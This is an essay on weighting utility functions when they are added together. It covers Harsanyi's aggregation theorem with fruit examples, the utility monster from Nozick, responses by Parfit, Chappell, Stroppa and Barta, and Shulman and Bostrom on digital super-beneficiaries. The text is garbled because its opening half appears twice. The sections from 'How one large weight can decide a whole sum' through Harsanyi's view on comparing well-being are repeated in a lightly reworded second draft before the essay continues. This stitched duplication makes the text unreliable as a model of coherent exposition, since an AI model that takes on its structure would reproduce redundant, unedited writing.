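# Extreme weights in utility functions: keeping one amplified preference from outweighing everything else while respecting values that are truly intense

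## How one large weight can decide a whole sum

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome a person or other agent might face, so that a more preferred gamble always has a higher expected number. Economists use utility functions to describe choice under risk, moral philosophers use them to compare policies that help some people and hurt others, and artificial intelligence researchers use them to specify what a machine should pursue. People in all three fields eventually want to add several utility functions together. To do so, they must choose a positive number to multiply each function by, called its weight, which determines how much that function counts. If one weight is large enough, the other functions stop mattering. But a large weight may be either a meaningless choice of units or a true record of how much something matters to somebody, and a rule strict enough to remove the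 meaningless weights may also remove the true ones.

### What the numbers record

Utility numbers come from choices involving gambles. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) illustrates this with a person who likes bananas most, coconuts least, and strawberries in between. A banana gets a utility of 1 and a coconut 0. The person then chooses between a strawberry for certain and a gamble that yields a banana with some probability and a coconut otherwise. The strawberry's utility is the probability of a banana at which the person is indifferent between the two options, say 0.7. If the same procedure puts an apple at 0.4, an even chance of a strawberry or an apple has a utility of 0.55, the average of the two.

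This works only for someone whose preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern formalized in the 1940s. Such a person can rank any two gambles and does so consistently. Adding the same chance of a third prospect to both gambles does not reverse the ranking, and a small enough probability can offset any outcome, however good or bad.

The procedure also works with endpoints other than bananas and coconuts. On a longer scale that runs from lemons to grapes, the coconut might be at 0.2 and the banana at 0.9. The strawberry then moves to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.69 and the apple to 0.48, and every choice between gambles stays the same. In general, if u is a utility function for some preferences, then so is au + b, for any b and any a above 0. Mathematicians call this a positive affine transformation. *Measure of Morality* (2025) also gives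 the standard converse result that any two utility functions for the same preferences differ only by such a transformation.

So we can multiply the fruit-lover's whole function by a million. The banana is now worth 1,000,000 and the strawberry 700,000, and the person is still indifferent between a strawberry and a 70% chance of a banana. Nobody watching this person choose could tell which function was in use, so a utility of 700,000 doesn't show strong feeling. The preferences do fix the proportion between differences in utility, so the strawberry is seven tenths of the way from coconut to banana on every scale.

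### What changes when functions are added

Multiplying a utility function by a constant starts to matter when the function is added to another. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Harsanyi (2008) imagines having a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and wanting to give it to whichever friend would enjoy it most. Suppose the ticket would raise one friend's function by 5 and another's by 8, so the second friend gets it. Now multiply the first friend's function by a million, which changes nothing about what that friend wants or would choose. The gain becomes 5,000,000, and the first friend gets the ticket instead. Harsanyi says that a sum of utilities therefore makes sense only if all of them are in the same units. Their zero points don't need to be comparable, because adding a constant to one function raises the total by the same amount whoever gets the ticket.

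Multiplying a whole utility function has a different effect from multiplying one part of it. Suppose a person values health at 10, friends at 8 and a collection of ten thousand stamps at 1, and the value of each is proportional to how much of it they have. One stamp is then worth 0.0001, and the person would give up the entire collection to avoid losing slightly more than a tenth of their health. If we multiply the whole function by a million, the values become 10,000,000, 8,000,000 and 1,000,000, and the person makes all the same trades.

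If we multiply only the stamp term, the values become 10, 8 and 1,000,000. A single stamp is now worth 100, while perfect health and every friendship together are worth 18, so the person would give up both for one stamp. No positive affine transformation turns the old function into this one, because the proportions between the values have changed. The new function describes a person with different preferences, whereas scaling the entire function would change only how much the same preferences count in a sum with others.

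Sums of this sort turn up in three places. One is within a single person, who has to weigh health, friends and stamps against each other. In principle, we can infer these weights from the person's trades. If they would accept no less than a tenth of their health in exchange for their whole stamp collection, they weight health ten times as heavily as the collection. Some philosophers doubt that such ratios always exist. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects that a utility function neglects the possibility that a person's values are incommensurable, meaning that no exchange rate between them is the right one.

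Sums can also combine the utilities of several people, and no one's private choices reveal the exchange rate between them. The fruit-lover's choices show how strawberries compare with bananas for that person, but not how the fruit-lover's strawberry compares with a neighbour's. Other sums combine hypotheses about what the right goal is, as when an agent is unsure which of two moral theories, or two readings of its instructions, is correct. The natural procedure is to multiply each hypothesis's utility function by the hypothesis's probability and add the results. *Loudness* (Fallenstein and Stiennon, 2014), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop note, points out that this procedure is not well defined without further information, because different utility functions for the same preferences can lead the agent to different choices. If a hypothesis has a probability of 1% and its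 utility function is multiplied by a million, it enters the sum with a factor of 10,000, against 0.99 for its rival.

### Harsanyi's theorem and the weights it leaves open

The main obstacle to avoiding this problem by not adding utilities at all is a theorem from Harsanyi (1955), *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*. Suppose every member of a group has preferences that satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and the ranking made on behalf of the group satisfies them too. Suppose also that the group's ranking places one prospect above another whenever the first is at least as good for everybody and better for somebody (the Pareto principle). Then the group's ranking must follow a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

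Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a short proof using two people, Ann, who likes apples, and Bob, who likes strawberries. Both like bananas most and coconuts least, so each has a scale from 0 for a coconut to 1 for a banana. The group's scale runs from 0, when both get coconuts, to 1, when both get bananas. On the group's scale, the outcome in which Ann gets a banana and Bob a coconut has some value w, and the reverse outcome has some value v.

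If an apple has utility a for Ann, then an apple for Ann and a coconut for Bob are worth aw to the group, because Ann finds the apple exactly as good as a chance a of a banana, and Bob gets a coconut either way. By the same reasoning, a strawberry for Bob (utility s) and a coconut for Ann are worth sv. In one coin toss, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both a coconut. In a second toss, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Each person faces the same even chance in both tosses, so by the Pareto principle the tosses are equally good. The first is worth half the value of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and the second is worth half of aw + sv. An apple for Ann and a strawberry for Bob are therefore worth the weighted sum aw + sv.

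Replacing the apple and the strawberry with bananas in the same formula gives w + v = 1, but the argument doesn't determine how to divide that 1 between the two weights. Suppose the apple is worth 0.6 to Ann and the strawberry 0.5 to Bob, and only one of them can get their fruit. With equal weights, Ann gets her apple, by 0.30 to 0.25. With a weight of 0.1 for Ann and 0.9 for Bob, Bob gets his strawberry, by 0.45 to 0.06. The axioms would still hold if Ann's weight were one in a million, though her preferences would then do little more than break ties.

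Dropping the weights from the formula does not help either. Since the unit of each person's scale is arbitrary, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note, one can always choose scales that include the weights and then write a plain sum. An unweighted total therefore looks more neutral than a weighted one but may contain any weights at all. Mononen, in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, states the standing criticism of the theorem that nobody can separate the weight on a person from that person's utility. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, start from the same problem and add further axioms to determine the weights.

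*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) shows the reason for the gap most clearly. It starts from Luce and Raiffa's remark that two people have no "outside thing" against which both could measure their utilities, and asks what might serve as one. For gambles over money, a candidate is any small shift of probability from one prize to another that everyone welcomes. If the gain from that shift counts as one unit for each person, the weights follow. But many shifts qualify, and they give different weights. Suppose the prizes are £0, £50 and £100, which Ann values at 0, 0.9 and 1 and Bob at 0, 0.5 and 1. If the unit is a shift from £0 to £100, both gain the same and their weights are equal. If it is a shift from £50 to £100, Ann gains 0.1 for Bob's 0.5, so her weight must be five times his. If it is a shift from £0 to £50, Ann gains 0.9 for Bob's 0.5, so his weight must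 be 1.8 times hers. Caradonna and Raines conclude that choosing among these common units takes additional economic or normative considerations.

Harsanyi thought that facts could largely determine the weights. In his 1955 paper, whether the weights have an objective basis or rest on value judgments depends on how much is known about the individuals. In his later dictionary entry, he argues that differences between people's utilities are caused by upbringing, genes and experience, so someone who knew the psychological laws could work out how much utility another person would get from a given situation. We know those laws poorly and will make mistakes, especially about people from very different backgrounds, but he denies that a judgment is meaningless because it may be wrong. If he is right, and levels of well-being can be compared, we can fix the weights by adding the modest premise that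 two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Everyone's utility then goes on the same scale. This seems to me the most natural way to complete the theorem, though all the difficulty now lies in comparing people's well-being.

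## How one large weight can decide a whole sum

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome a person or other agent might face, so that a more preferred gamble always has the higher expected number. Economists use utility functions to describe choice under risk, moral philosophers use them to compare policies that help some people and hurt others, and AI researchers use them to specify what a machine should pursue. People in all three fields eventually want to add several utility functions together, and they must first choose a positive number, called a weight, to multiply each one by. If one weight is large enough, the other functions stop mattering. A large weight may come from a meaningless choice of units, or it may reflect how much something truly matters to somebody, and a rule strict enough to remove the first kind may also remove the second.

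### What the numbers record

The numbers in a utility function come from preferences between gambles. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) illustrate this with fruit in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. Suppose someone likes bananas most and coconuts least, with strawberries in between. A banana gets a utility of 1 and a coconut gets 0. The person then compares a strawberry for certain with a gamble that yields a banana with some probability and a coconut otherwise. The strawberry's utility is the probability of a banana at which the person is indifferent between the two options. If that is 0.7, and the same procedure puts an apple at 0.4, then an even chance of a strawberry or an apple has a utility of 0.55, the average of their utilities.

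This works only for someone whose preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the first such result in the 1940s. Under these axioms, a person can rank any two gambles and does so consistently. Adding the same chance of a third prospect to both gambles does not reverse the ranking, and a small enough probability can offset how good or bad any outcome is.

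The procedure also works with endpoints other than bananas and coconuts. On a longer scale that runs from lemons to grapes, the coconut might be at 0.2 and the banana at 0.9. The strawberry then moves to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.69 and the apple to 0.48, and every choice between gambles stays the same. In general, if u is a utility function for some preferences, then so is au + b, for any b and any positive a. Mathematicians call this a positive affine transformation. *Measure of Morality* (2025) gives the standard converse result that any two utility functions for the same preferences differ only by such a transformation.

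Multiplying the fruit-lover's whole function by a million puts the banana at 1,000,000 and the strawberry at 700,000, but the person is still indifferent between a strawberry and a 70% chance of a banana. Nobody could tell the two functions apart by watching this person choose, so a utility of 700,000 is no evidence of strong feeling. The preferences do determine the ratios between differences in utility, so the strawberry is seven tenths of the way from coconut to banana on every scale.

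### What addition changes

The multiplier starts to matter once a second function is involved. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, a dictionary entry, the economist Harsanyi (2008) imagines that he has a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and wants to give it to a close friend, partly according to who would enjoy it most. Suppose the ticket raises one friend's function by 5 and another's by 8, so the second friend gets it. Multiplying the first friend's function by a million changes nothing about what that friend wants or would choose, but it raises the gain to 5,000,000, and the ticket goes to the first friend instead. Adding a constant would not change who gets the ticket, since it raises the total by the same amount either way. A sum of utilities therefore makes sense, as Harsanyi insists, only if they are all in the same units, though their zero points can differ.

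Multiplying a whole utility function has a different effect from multiplying one part of it. Suppose a person values full health at 10, friends at 8 and a collection of ten thousand stamps at 1. For simplicity, suppose also that the value of each is proportional to how much of it the person has. One stamp is then worth 0.0001, and the person would give up the entire collection to avoid losing a little more than a tenth of their health. Multiplying the whole function by a million raises the values to 10,000,000, 8,000,000 and 1,000,000, but the person still makes all the same trades.

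Multiplying only the stamp term changes the values to 10, 8 and 1,000,000. A single stamp is now worth 100, while perfect health and every friendship together come to 18, so the person would give up both for one stamp. No positive affine transformation turns the old function into this one, because the proportions between the values have changed, and the new function describes a person with different preferences. Scaling the entire function would have kept the person's preferences the same and changed only how much they count in a sum with others.

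Sums like this appear in three places. One is within a single person, who has to weigh health, friends and a stamp collection against each other. In principle, the person's own trades reveal the weights. Someone who is only just willing to give up the whole collection for a tenth of their health values full health ten times as much as the collection. But such ratios may not always exist. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects that utility functions neglect the possibility that a person's values are incommensurable, meaning that no exchange rate between them is the right one.

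Sums can also combine the utilities of several people, but one person's trades don't reveal the exchange rate between people. The fruit-lover's choices show how strawberries compare with bananas for the fruit-lover, but not how the fruit-lover's strawberry compares with a neighbour's. Other sums combine several hypotheses about what the right goal is, as when an agent is unsure which of two moral theories is correct. The obvious procedure is to multiply each hypothesis's utility function by the hypothesis's probability and add up the results. Fallenstein and Stiennon (2014) point out in *Loudness*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop note, that this procedure is not well defined without further information, because different utility functions for the same preferences can lead the agent to different choices. For example, if a hypothesis has a probability of 1% and its utility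 function is multiplied by a million, its weight in the sum is 10,000, while its rival's is 0.99.

### Harsanyi's theorem and the weights it leaves open

The main obstacle to avoiding addition altogether is a theorem that Harsanyi proved in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1955). Suppose every member of a group has preferences that satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and the ranking someone makes on the group's behalf satisfies them too. Suppose also that this ranking puts one prospect above another whenever the first is at least as good for everybody and better for somebody (the Pareto principle). Then the group's ranking must follow a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

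Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a short proof using two people, Ann, who likes apples, and Bob, who likes strawberries. Both like bananas most and coconuts least, so each has a scale from 0 for a coconut to 1 for a banana. The group's scale runs from 0, when both get coconuts, to 1, when both get bananas. On the group's scale, the outcome in which Ann gets a banana and Bob a coconut has some value w, and the reverse outcome has some value v.

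Suppose an apple has utility a for Ann. An apple for Ann and a coconut for Bob are then worth aw to the group, because the apple is exactly as good for Ann as a chance a of a banana, and Bob gets his coconut either way. By the same reasoning, a strawberry for Bob (utility s) and a coconut for Ann are worth sv. Consider two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob his strawberry, and tails gives both a coconut. In the second, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Bob his strawberry and Ann a coconut. Each of them faces the same even chance in both tosses, so by the Pareto principle the tosses are equally good. Half the value of an apple for Ann and a strawberry for Bob therefore equals half of aw + sv, so together they are worth the weighted sum aw + sv.

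If bananas replace the apple and the strawberry, the same formula gives w + v = 1. The argument doesn't determine how to split that total between the two weights. Suppose the apple is worth 0.6 to Ann and the strawberry is worth 0.5 to Bob, but only one of them can have their fruit. With equal weights, Ann gets her apple, by 0.30 to 0.25. With a weight of 0.1 for Ann and 0.9 for Bob, Bob gets his strawberry, by 0.45 to 0.06. The axioms would still hold if Ann's weight were one in a million, though her preferences would then do little more than break ties.

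Dropping the weights from the formula does not help. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that the unit of each person's scale is arbitrary, so one can always choose scales that have the weights built in and then write a plain sum. An unweighted total may therefore contain any weights at all, even though it looks more neutral than a weighted one. Mononen, in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, attributes this to the expected utility framework itself, because a person's weight cannot be separated from that person's utility within the framework but often can be outside it. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, stay within the framework and add axioms to determine the weights.

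Luce and Raiffa once remarked that two people seem to have no "outside thing" against which both could measure their utilities. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) asks what might serve as one. For gambles over money, a candidate is any shift of probability that everyone welcomes. If the gain from that shift counts as one unit for each person, the weights follow. But many shifts qualify, and they can give different weights. Suppose the prizes are £0, £50 and £100, which Ann values at 0, 0.9 and 1 and Bob at 0, 0.5 and 1. If the unit is a shift from £0 to £100, both gain the same and their weights are equal. If it is a shift from £50 to £100, Ann gains only 0.1 and Bob gains 0.5, so her weight must be five times his to make the two gains equal. A shift from £0 to £50 gives Bob the larger weight. According to Caradonna and Raines, choosing among these units takes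 further economic or normative considerations.

Harsanyi thought that facts could do much to determine the weights. In his 1955 paper, whether the weights have an objective basis or rest on value judgments depends on how much information about the individuals is available. His later dictionary entry traces the differences between people's utilities to genes, education and experience, so someone who knew the psychological laws could work out how much utility another person would get from a given situation. Nobody knows those laws well, and mistakes are likely, especially about people from very different backgrounds, but he denies that a judgment is meaningless because it may be wrong. If he is right, putting everyone's utility on the same scale takes only one more modest premise, that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. The remaining difficulty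 is in comparing well-being, which is probably where it belongs.

Even a common scale would not guarantee that the numbers measure how much an outcome matters to someone. They come from gambles, and Ann's 0.9 for £50 may mean that £50 does her nearly as much good as £100, or only that she dislikes risk. Amartya Sen therefore objects, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree, that the theorem supports adding up well-being only if utility rises in a straight line with well-being. If utility were instead the square root of well-being, two people with five units each would total about 4.5, and one person with ten beside one with none would total about 3.2. The sum would favour the worse off even without a special term for equality. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, an essay on machines that act for humanity as a whole, argues against adding such a term, because intuitions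 about how to share good things need not carry over to utility. Anyone who accepts the axioms has to limit an extreme weight by choosing the weights differently, because changing the sum itself would violate the axioms.

### Where a very large weight comes from

A multiplier of a million can have three different origins. It may be an accident of units, as with the friend and the concert ticket. In that case, removing it loses nothing, because it carried no information about anyone.

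A large weight may also come from exaggeration or error. People who know their answers will be added up have a reason to inflate them, and a misplaced decimal point can distort the sum just as much. People can also be sincere but wrong about how much they enjoy something. Harsanyi describes a group who claim great enjoyment from a very esoteric form of abstract art that leaves him cold, and he admits he may have no way to tell whether they really enjoy it or are deceiving themselves. He thought such cases were rare and had little practical importance. That is plausible for concert tickets and income support, but less so when people report their own numbers and benefit from large ones.

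An extreme weight may also reflect a preference that is truly intense. Peitler and Schlag retell an example by Pearce about five kindergarten children and two options. Four of the children prefer the first option, which gives each of them 1,001 toys instead of 1,000. The fifth has a fatal illness that the second option cures; under the first, this child dies a long and terrifying death. The first option wins a headcount four to one, but hardly anyone would accept that result. Correcting it takes information from outside the pair of options, namely how each of the four would rank an outcome in which they themselves died. Compared with avoiding that outcome, one extra toy is worth almost nothing. The fifth child's preference therefore deserves an enormous weight relative to the others, and a rule against enormous weights would rule out saving the child. The same reasoning becomes uncomfortable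 when applied to Robert Nozick's utility monster, an imagined being who gains more from any resource than everyone else loses by giving it up.

### Four questions for any method

Expressing someone's preferences in larger numbers should not change the result. A plain sum of whatever numbers people submit fails this test, because its outcome depends on the scale each person chose.

Majority voting ignores the magnitude of preferences, so changing the units they are measured in doesn't affect the result. But this also means that it gives a life no more weight than a trinket, so the four children get their toys.

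Whether people gain by overstating their preferences is a separate question from units, because a person can misreport the proportions as well as the scale. If the fruit-lover rates strawberries at 0 instead of 0.7, they are claiming to find strawberries as bad as coconuts, and correcting for units won't undo that claim.

If each person has a fixed amount of influence, someone with one narrow wish might outvote everybody else. A person who cares about health, friends, work and a dozen other things has to spread their influence across all of them, while a collector who wants only one particular stamp can put all of it on the stamp.

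## Nozick's utility monster: when the intensity is real

Few people would object to letting the dying kindergarten child's preference outweigh four preferences for an extra toy, because the child gains vastly more from the cure than the others lose. Robert Nozick imagined a being that gains vastly more from every resource than others lose by giving it up. He introduced this utility monster in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) as an objection to utilitarianism. Utilitarianism ranks actions by the total utility they produce, so it seems to require sacrificing everyone else to the monster, which Nozick found unacceptable.

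### Equal weights, unequal gains

Just before introducing the utility monster, Nozick describes the utilitarian calculation as a table with a row for each policy and a column for each individual. The entries are utilities, and the utilitarian picks the row with the highest total, counting every column once. The monster's column gets no extra weight and decides the result only because its entries are so large. The multiplier of a million in the concert example did not correspond to anything about the friend, but shrinking the monster's entries would misstate how much it gains.

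Nozick holds that there are limits, called side constraints, on what anyone may do to a person, however large the total benefit. His reason, as given in *Reason* magazine's review, *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, is that each person has a separate life, so "no one may be sacrificed for others". The reviewer agreed but complained that Nozick says little about the foundations of such rights.

Nozick brings up the utility monster while discussing animals, where he considers a position he labels "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". It allows people to sacrifice animals whenever the benefits exceed the losses, but never allows people to be sacrificed for animals. If people always got far more utility from killing an animal than the animal lost, this position would almost always let them kill it, and he thinks that makes animals too subordinate. He also doubts that the constraint protecting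 people is absolute. Causing one person slight discomfort might be permissible if it saved 10,000 animals from excruciating suffering. But if sufficiently intense suffering can override the constraint, applying it still requires comparing intensities.

### Dividing a resource with a monster

Suppose a thousand ordinary people and one monster share 1,000 units of a resource. An ordinary person with x units has a utility of √x, so the first unit adds 1 and the next three together add another 1. The monster gains 100 from every unit. Suppose also that all these numbers measure well-being on the same scale.

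An ordinary person with x units of the resource gains utility at a rate of 1/(2√x) per extra unit. While that rate is below the monster's rate of 100, moving the resource to the monster increases the total. The two rates are equal when √x = 1/200, or x = 0.000025. The total is therefore highest when each ordinary person keeps 0.000025 units, for a utility of 0.005, and the monster gets the other 999.975 units, for a utility of 99,997.5. Dividing everything equally among the ordinary people would give each of them a utility of 1, but the total would be only 1,000.

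More generally, a monster that gains k per unit leaves each person 1/(4k²) units, provided there are enough units to give everyone that much. A monster ten times as efficient leaves each person a hundredth as much. Even a monster with k = 1, for whom every unit is as good as an ordinary person's first, takes 750 of the 1,000 units and leaves everyone else a quarter of a unit each.

Barta (2021), in *A Bestiary of Utility Monsters*, classifies monsters by the shape of the curve relating their utility to what they consume. Barta would call the monster in this example "sub-optimal". The ordinary people have priority until their rate of gain falls to the monster's constant rate, well before they have as much as they want, and the monster takes everything from then on. A "universal" monster gains more than anyone else at every level of consumption. The monster here becomes universal if we replace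 the ordinary people's √x with the natural logarithm of 1 + x, which never rises faster than 1 per unit, and they then get nothing.

Some of Barta's other monsters are less threatening. A "supra-optimal" monster gains faster the more it has, so the others can satisfy themselves fully before it consumes the rest without limit. A "para-optimal" monster always gains something from another unit, but less each time, and ends up sharing with everyone else. An "optimal" monster eventually has enough, like Barta's giants, who get as much from a pound of food as two miniature people do, in a world where both can eat their fill.

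A being could also be a utility monster for only one good. If it gained 100 units of utility from each unit of chocolate but only √x from x units of anything else, maximising total utility would take away other people's chocolate but little else. The sick child is like this with medicine, and needs only one cure. Perhaps the child's enormous claim troubles nobody because it is limited in this way, whereas Nozick's monster always has a claim to more.

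Barta accepts the optimal and para-optimal monsters and tries to rule out the others, arguing that they would need infinite resources, which nobody can have an obligation to provide, and that a finite mind probably could not contain unlimited utility. But Barta concedes that one could redefine the monster as a being that wants all the resources there are. This concession matters a lot in the example, because the monster only has to gain steadily over 1,000 units, and its response to the 1,001st makes no difference.

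### Whether anyone can imagine such a life

Derek Parfit doubted the example for a different reason. In a 1984 passage that Barta quotes, he says the monster's life would have to be millions of times as worth living as the best life we know. He compares the gap between that life and ours to the gap between ours and the life of a barely conscious creature such as an oyster. He thought the example lost much of its force because we cannot imagine the monster's life even dimly.

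In *Negative Utility Monsters*, Chappell uses this to explain why the example seems so damning. When people try to picture the monster, they picture a creature whose well-being has a modest upper limit and mistake it for the one Nozick described. They judge correctly that killing everyone to make that creature a little happier would be terrible. But doing so would also reduce total utility, so their judgment doesn't conflict with utilitarianism.

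The monster is easier to imagine if it gets more time instead of more intense pleasure. If each sacrifice gives it another century of good life, its total well-being could grow very large without any moment being beyond our experience. Chappell doubts that well-being adds up in this way. It would be imprudent to give up fifty more good years for an equal chance of a hundred good years or immediate death, so a hundred years seem to be worth less than twice as much as fifty. One explanation is that most people can complete the central projects of their lives within a normal lifespan. But the gamble is weak evidence, because someone might also refuse it out of caution about risk.

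In *The Monstrous Conclusion*, Stroppa points out that Parfit's test is hard to apply evenly. Parfit put more trust in examples involving enormous populations, yet we cannot imagine many billions of people either. In both cases we can understand the claim that no quantity would be enough, even if we cannot picture the quantity. Stroppa also sees no clear reason why the laws of nature should limit one individual's well-being. Parfit's doubt is a good reason to distrust the horror people feel at the example, but it does not show that the monster is impossible. The k = 1 monster is easy enough to describe, since it never tires of what an ordinary person enjoys once.

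### Giving priority to the worse off

A utility monster can gain a great deal from resources without being happy. Chappell imagines one that is very long-lived, cannot die and suffers immensely at every moment. Its well-being can be arbitrarily far below zero, because there is no plausible limit on how bad accumulated suffering can be. Suppose we have some unowned resources, and any amount that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare the monster a year of torture. Utilitarianism implies that we should give the monster everything, and Chappell finds that very plausible.

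People who object to the happy monster but not the suffering one may be relying on prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Suppose, in the earlier example, that the moral value of a life is the square root of its well-being. Ordinary people then get about 0.74 units each instead of 0.000025, while the monster gets about 256. But if the monster gains a million per unit instead of 100, each person's share falls to about 0.004. This amount of priority therefore reduces the monster's share, but a monster with large enough gains still takes almost everything.

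Stroppa proposes to stop the utility monster by capping how much any one individual's well-being can matter morally, without capping the well-being itself. For instance, the moral value of a life with well-being w might be w/(1 + w), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. A thousand people with well-being 1 each then have a combined moral value of 500, while a monster always contributes less than 1. The drawback is that large gains to people who are already well off hardly count. Someone with well-being 99 has a moral value of 0.99, so no further benefit to them, however large, could outweigh raising somebody else from 0 to 0.011. Stroppa accepts a drawback of this kind as less bad than the alternative.

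Stroppa calls that alternative the Monstrous Conclusion: for any population, however large and happy, there is a better one consisting of a single individual. Theories that maximise either total or average well-being imply it. The two populations are different ways the world might be, so nobody has to die, and a population of one contains no inequality. This means that neither side constraints against sacrificing people nor concerns about inequality can explain what is wrong with the conclusion. If it still seems absurd, the objection must be to how much one individual's well-being counts.

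Giving priority to the worse off can also create a new kind of monster. Chappell credits Theron Pummer with observing that someone might be so much worse off than everyone else that the slightest relief for them would justify imposing great harms on the rest. The suffering monster already gains more per unit than anyone else, and a prioritarian gives those gains extra weight because it is so badly off. Under some versions of the view, this extra weight could grow without limit.

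### Accepting the conclusion

Some utilitarians accept the verdict. One commenter on *Destroying the Utility Monster*, a forum post that tries to remove the monster by rescaling utility, replied that there was "nothing to be fixed". The commenter argued that a moral theory is useful because it can correct our intuitions, so changing the theory whenever it surprises us defeats that purpose. Another commenter answered that when reasoning and intuition conflict, the reasoning is sometimes at fault, and the first commenter conceded that the point had been too strong.

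In a more careful defence, Chappell supposes that the suffering monster could get relief only from resources that people already hold and would die without. To avoid complications about future generations, he also supposes that humanity has only a few years left in any case. Chappell admits that the utilitarian verdict is much less obvious here but still thinks it defensible. Each person would lose a great deal, though far less than centuries of torture, and happening to hold the resources may not justify keeping them.

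This supports accepting the verdict for a monster in agony, but it helps little with one that is already blissful. An example in Chappell's paper shows that even the case of suffering is disputable. The monster is at −220, nine others are at −200, and there are ten units of aid, each of which can raise the monster by 2 or one of the others by 1. Giving the monster all ten units brings everyone to −200, while giving each of them one unit leaves the monster at −218 and the others at −199. Some people prefer the second distribution because everyone gets something. Chappell thinks an equal split would be unfair to the one with the greatest need, which seems right here, particularly because giving the monster everything also leaves everyone equally well off.

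### Whether the word "monster" means anything

A third commenter on *Destroying the Utility Monster* rejects the premise, objecting that utility is only a convenient formalism for describing decisions and cannot be compared across persons. On this view, we cannot infer from a large number in somebody's utility function how much they gain, because the scale is arbitrary.

The reply works if utility represents only preferences, because whether the being is a monster then depends on the scale chosen for its utility function. Dividing the monster's function by 10,000 reduces its gain to 0.01 per unit without changing its choices. Maximising the sum now gives all 1,000 units to the ordinary people, who still gain at a rate of 0.5 when they have one unit each.

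A hedonist, who thinks well-being consists of pleasure and the absence of pain, cannot use this reply. If the monster gets a hundred times as much pleasure from a unit as an ordinary person gets from their first unit, dividing by 10,000 would misstate a fact about the monster. The other replies also depend on facts of this kind. Parfit's doubt concerns how high a level of well-being is possible, prioritarians must know who is worse off, and anyone who accepts the verdict must believe that the monster's gains really exceed everyone else's losses. An absolute side constraint doesn't require comparing people's well-being, but a constraint with exceptions for extreme suffering does.

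A defender of pure preferences could choose a common scale by convention, as *Destroying the Utility Monster* does. The post divides each positive utility by the person's total positive utility, so everyone's total is 1 and nobody has a greater capacity for utility than anyone else. Under this rule, the ordinary people get all 1,000 units and the monster gets none, although on the original scale it would gain at 200 times their rate. That result is right if the 100 came from an arbitrary choice of units, but a serious mistake if it measured relief from pain. A commenter asked whether cats and bacteria should also have the same range as people. The post's author replied that the system covers only humans, and another commenter pointed out that this excludes utility monsters by assumption.

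In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, a paper on what people might owe to conscious machines, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) agree that comparing preferences across individuals requires some additional structure. But they have several reservations about methods that give everyone's preferences an equal say. A digital thermostat might get the same weight as a psychologically complex mind. Such methods also ignore the emotions we ordinarily use to judge how strongly someone wants something. And they give powerful agents no more weight than powerless ones, so the powerful may have no reason to cooperate. Setting weights by bargaining power would solve the last problem, but they think it comes dangerously close to saying that might makes right.

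### How digital minds could become monsters

Shulman and Bostrom argue that advanced technology could produce real beings of roughly the kind Nozick described. They call them super-beneficiaries, avoiding the word "monster" as potentially offensive, and define them as superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources. They distinguish them from super-patients, whose interests would count for more because of a higher moral status. A super-beneficiary could have the same moral status as a human and still have a much stronger claim to a scarce resource. They assume that suitably designed machines could be conscious, although some accounts of moral status do not require consciousness.

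They describe nine routes, several of which depend on digital minds being cheap or fast. Software is easy to copy, so digital minds could multiply much faster than people. They might also cost far less to keep alive. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would provide 120 months of life instead of one. Digital minds might also think thousands of times faster than humans, fitting many subjective years into one calendar year. Running faster requires more hardware, but at first subjective time would grow almost in proportion to spending. One individual could therefore keep gaining from wealth at a nearly constant rate, which is what made the monster in the example so hard to satisfy. These gains would come from more subjective time and would not require pleasures that humans cannot imagine.

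Other routes make experience itself better. In humans, boredom and tolerance reduce the pleasure of repeated good things, and a designer could leave these out. An engineered mind could also have pleasures stronger than ours, as intense as the worst human pains. Natural selection would have favored especially powerful pain, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters nearly as much. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that creating such intense pleasures is more speculative than removing boredom.

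The remaining routes depend on what well-being is. If it consists of satisfied preferences, a mind could want something that takes no resources to provide, such as the existence of at least fourteen stars. Unusually strong preferences are harder to make sense of, because there is no clear common unit for comparing strength between minds. If well-being includes goods such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, digital minds might have more of those as well. They could also be built at whatever size produces the most well-being for the resources used. That size might be far smaller or larger than a human brain, since it would be something of a coincidence if human minds were already the most efficient size.

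### What people would owe them

If super-beneficiaries already existed, simple utilitarianism would require us to give them everything and let humanity perish once we were no longer useful. Shulman and Bostrom argue that people with more ordinary moral views would face a milder version of the problem. Suppose a government pays everyone a basic income, and digital minds multiply until they vastly outnumber us. An equal payment would eventually fall below what a human needs to survive. Aiming for equal benefits would make things worse for humans, because the money that keeps a person alive for a day might keep a digital mind alive for a year.

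We could avoid this by favouring humans, but Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar arguments to justify oppressing other groups. We could also choose not to create such minds. This is easier to justify if morality concerns only people who already exist, but a strict version of that view would also give us no reason to protect future generations from climate change.

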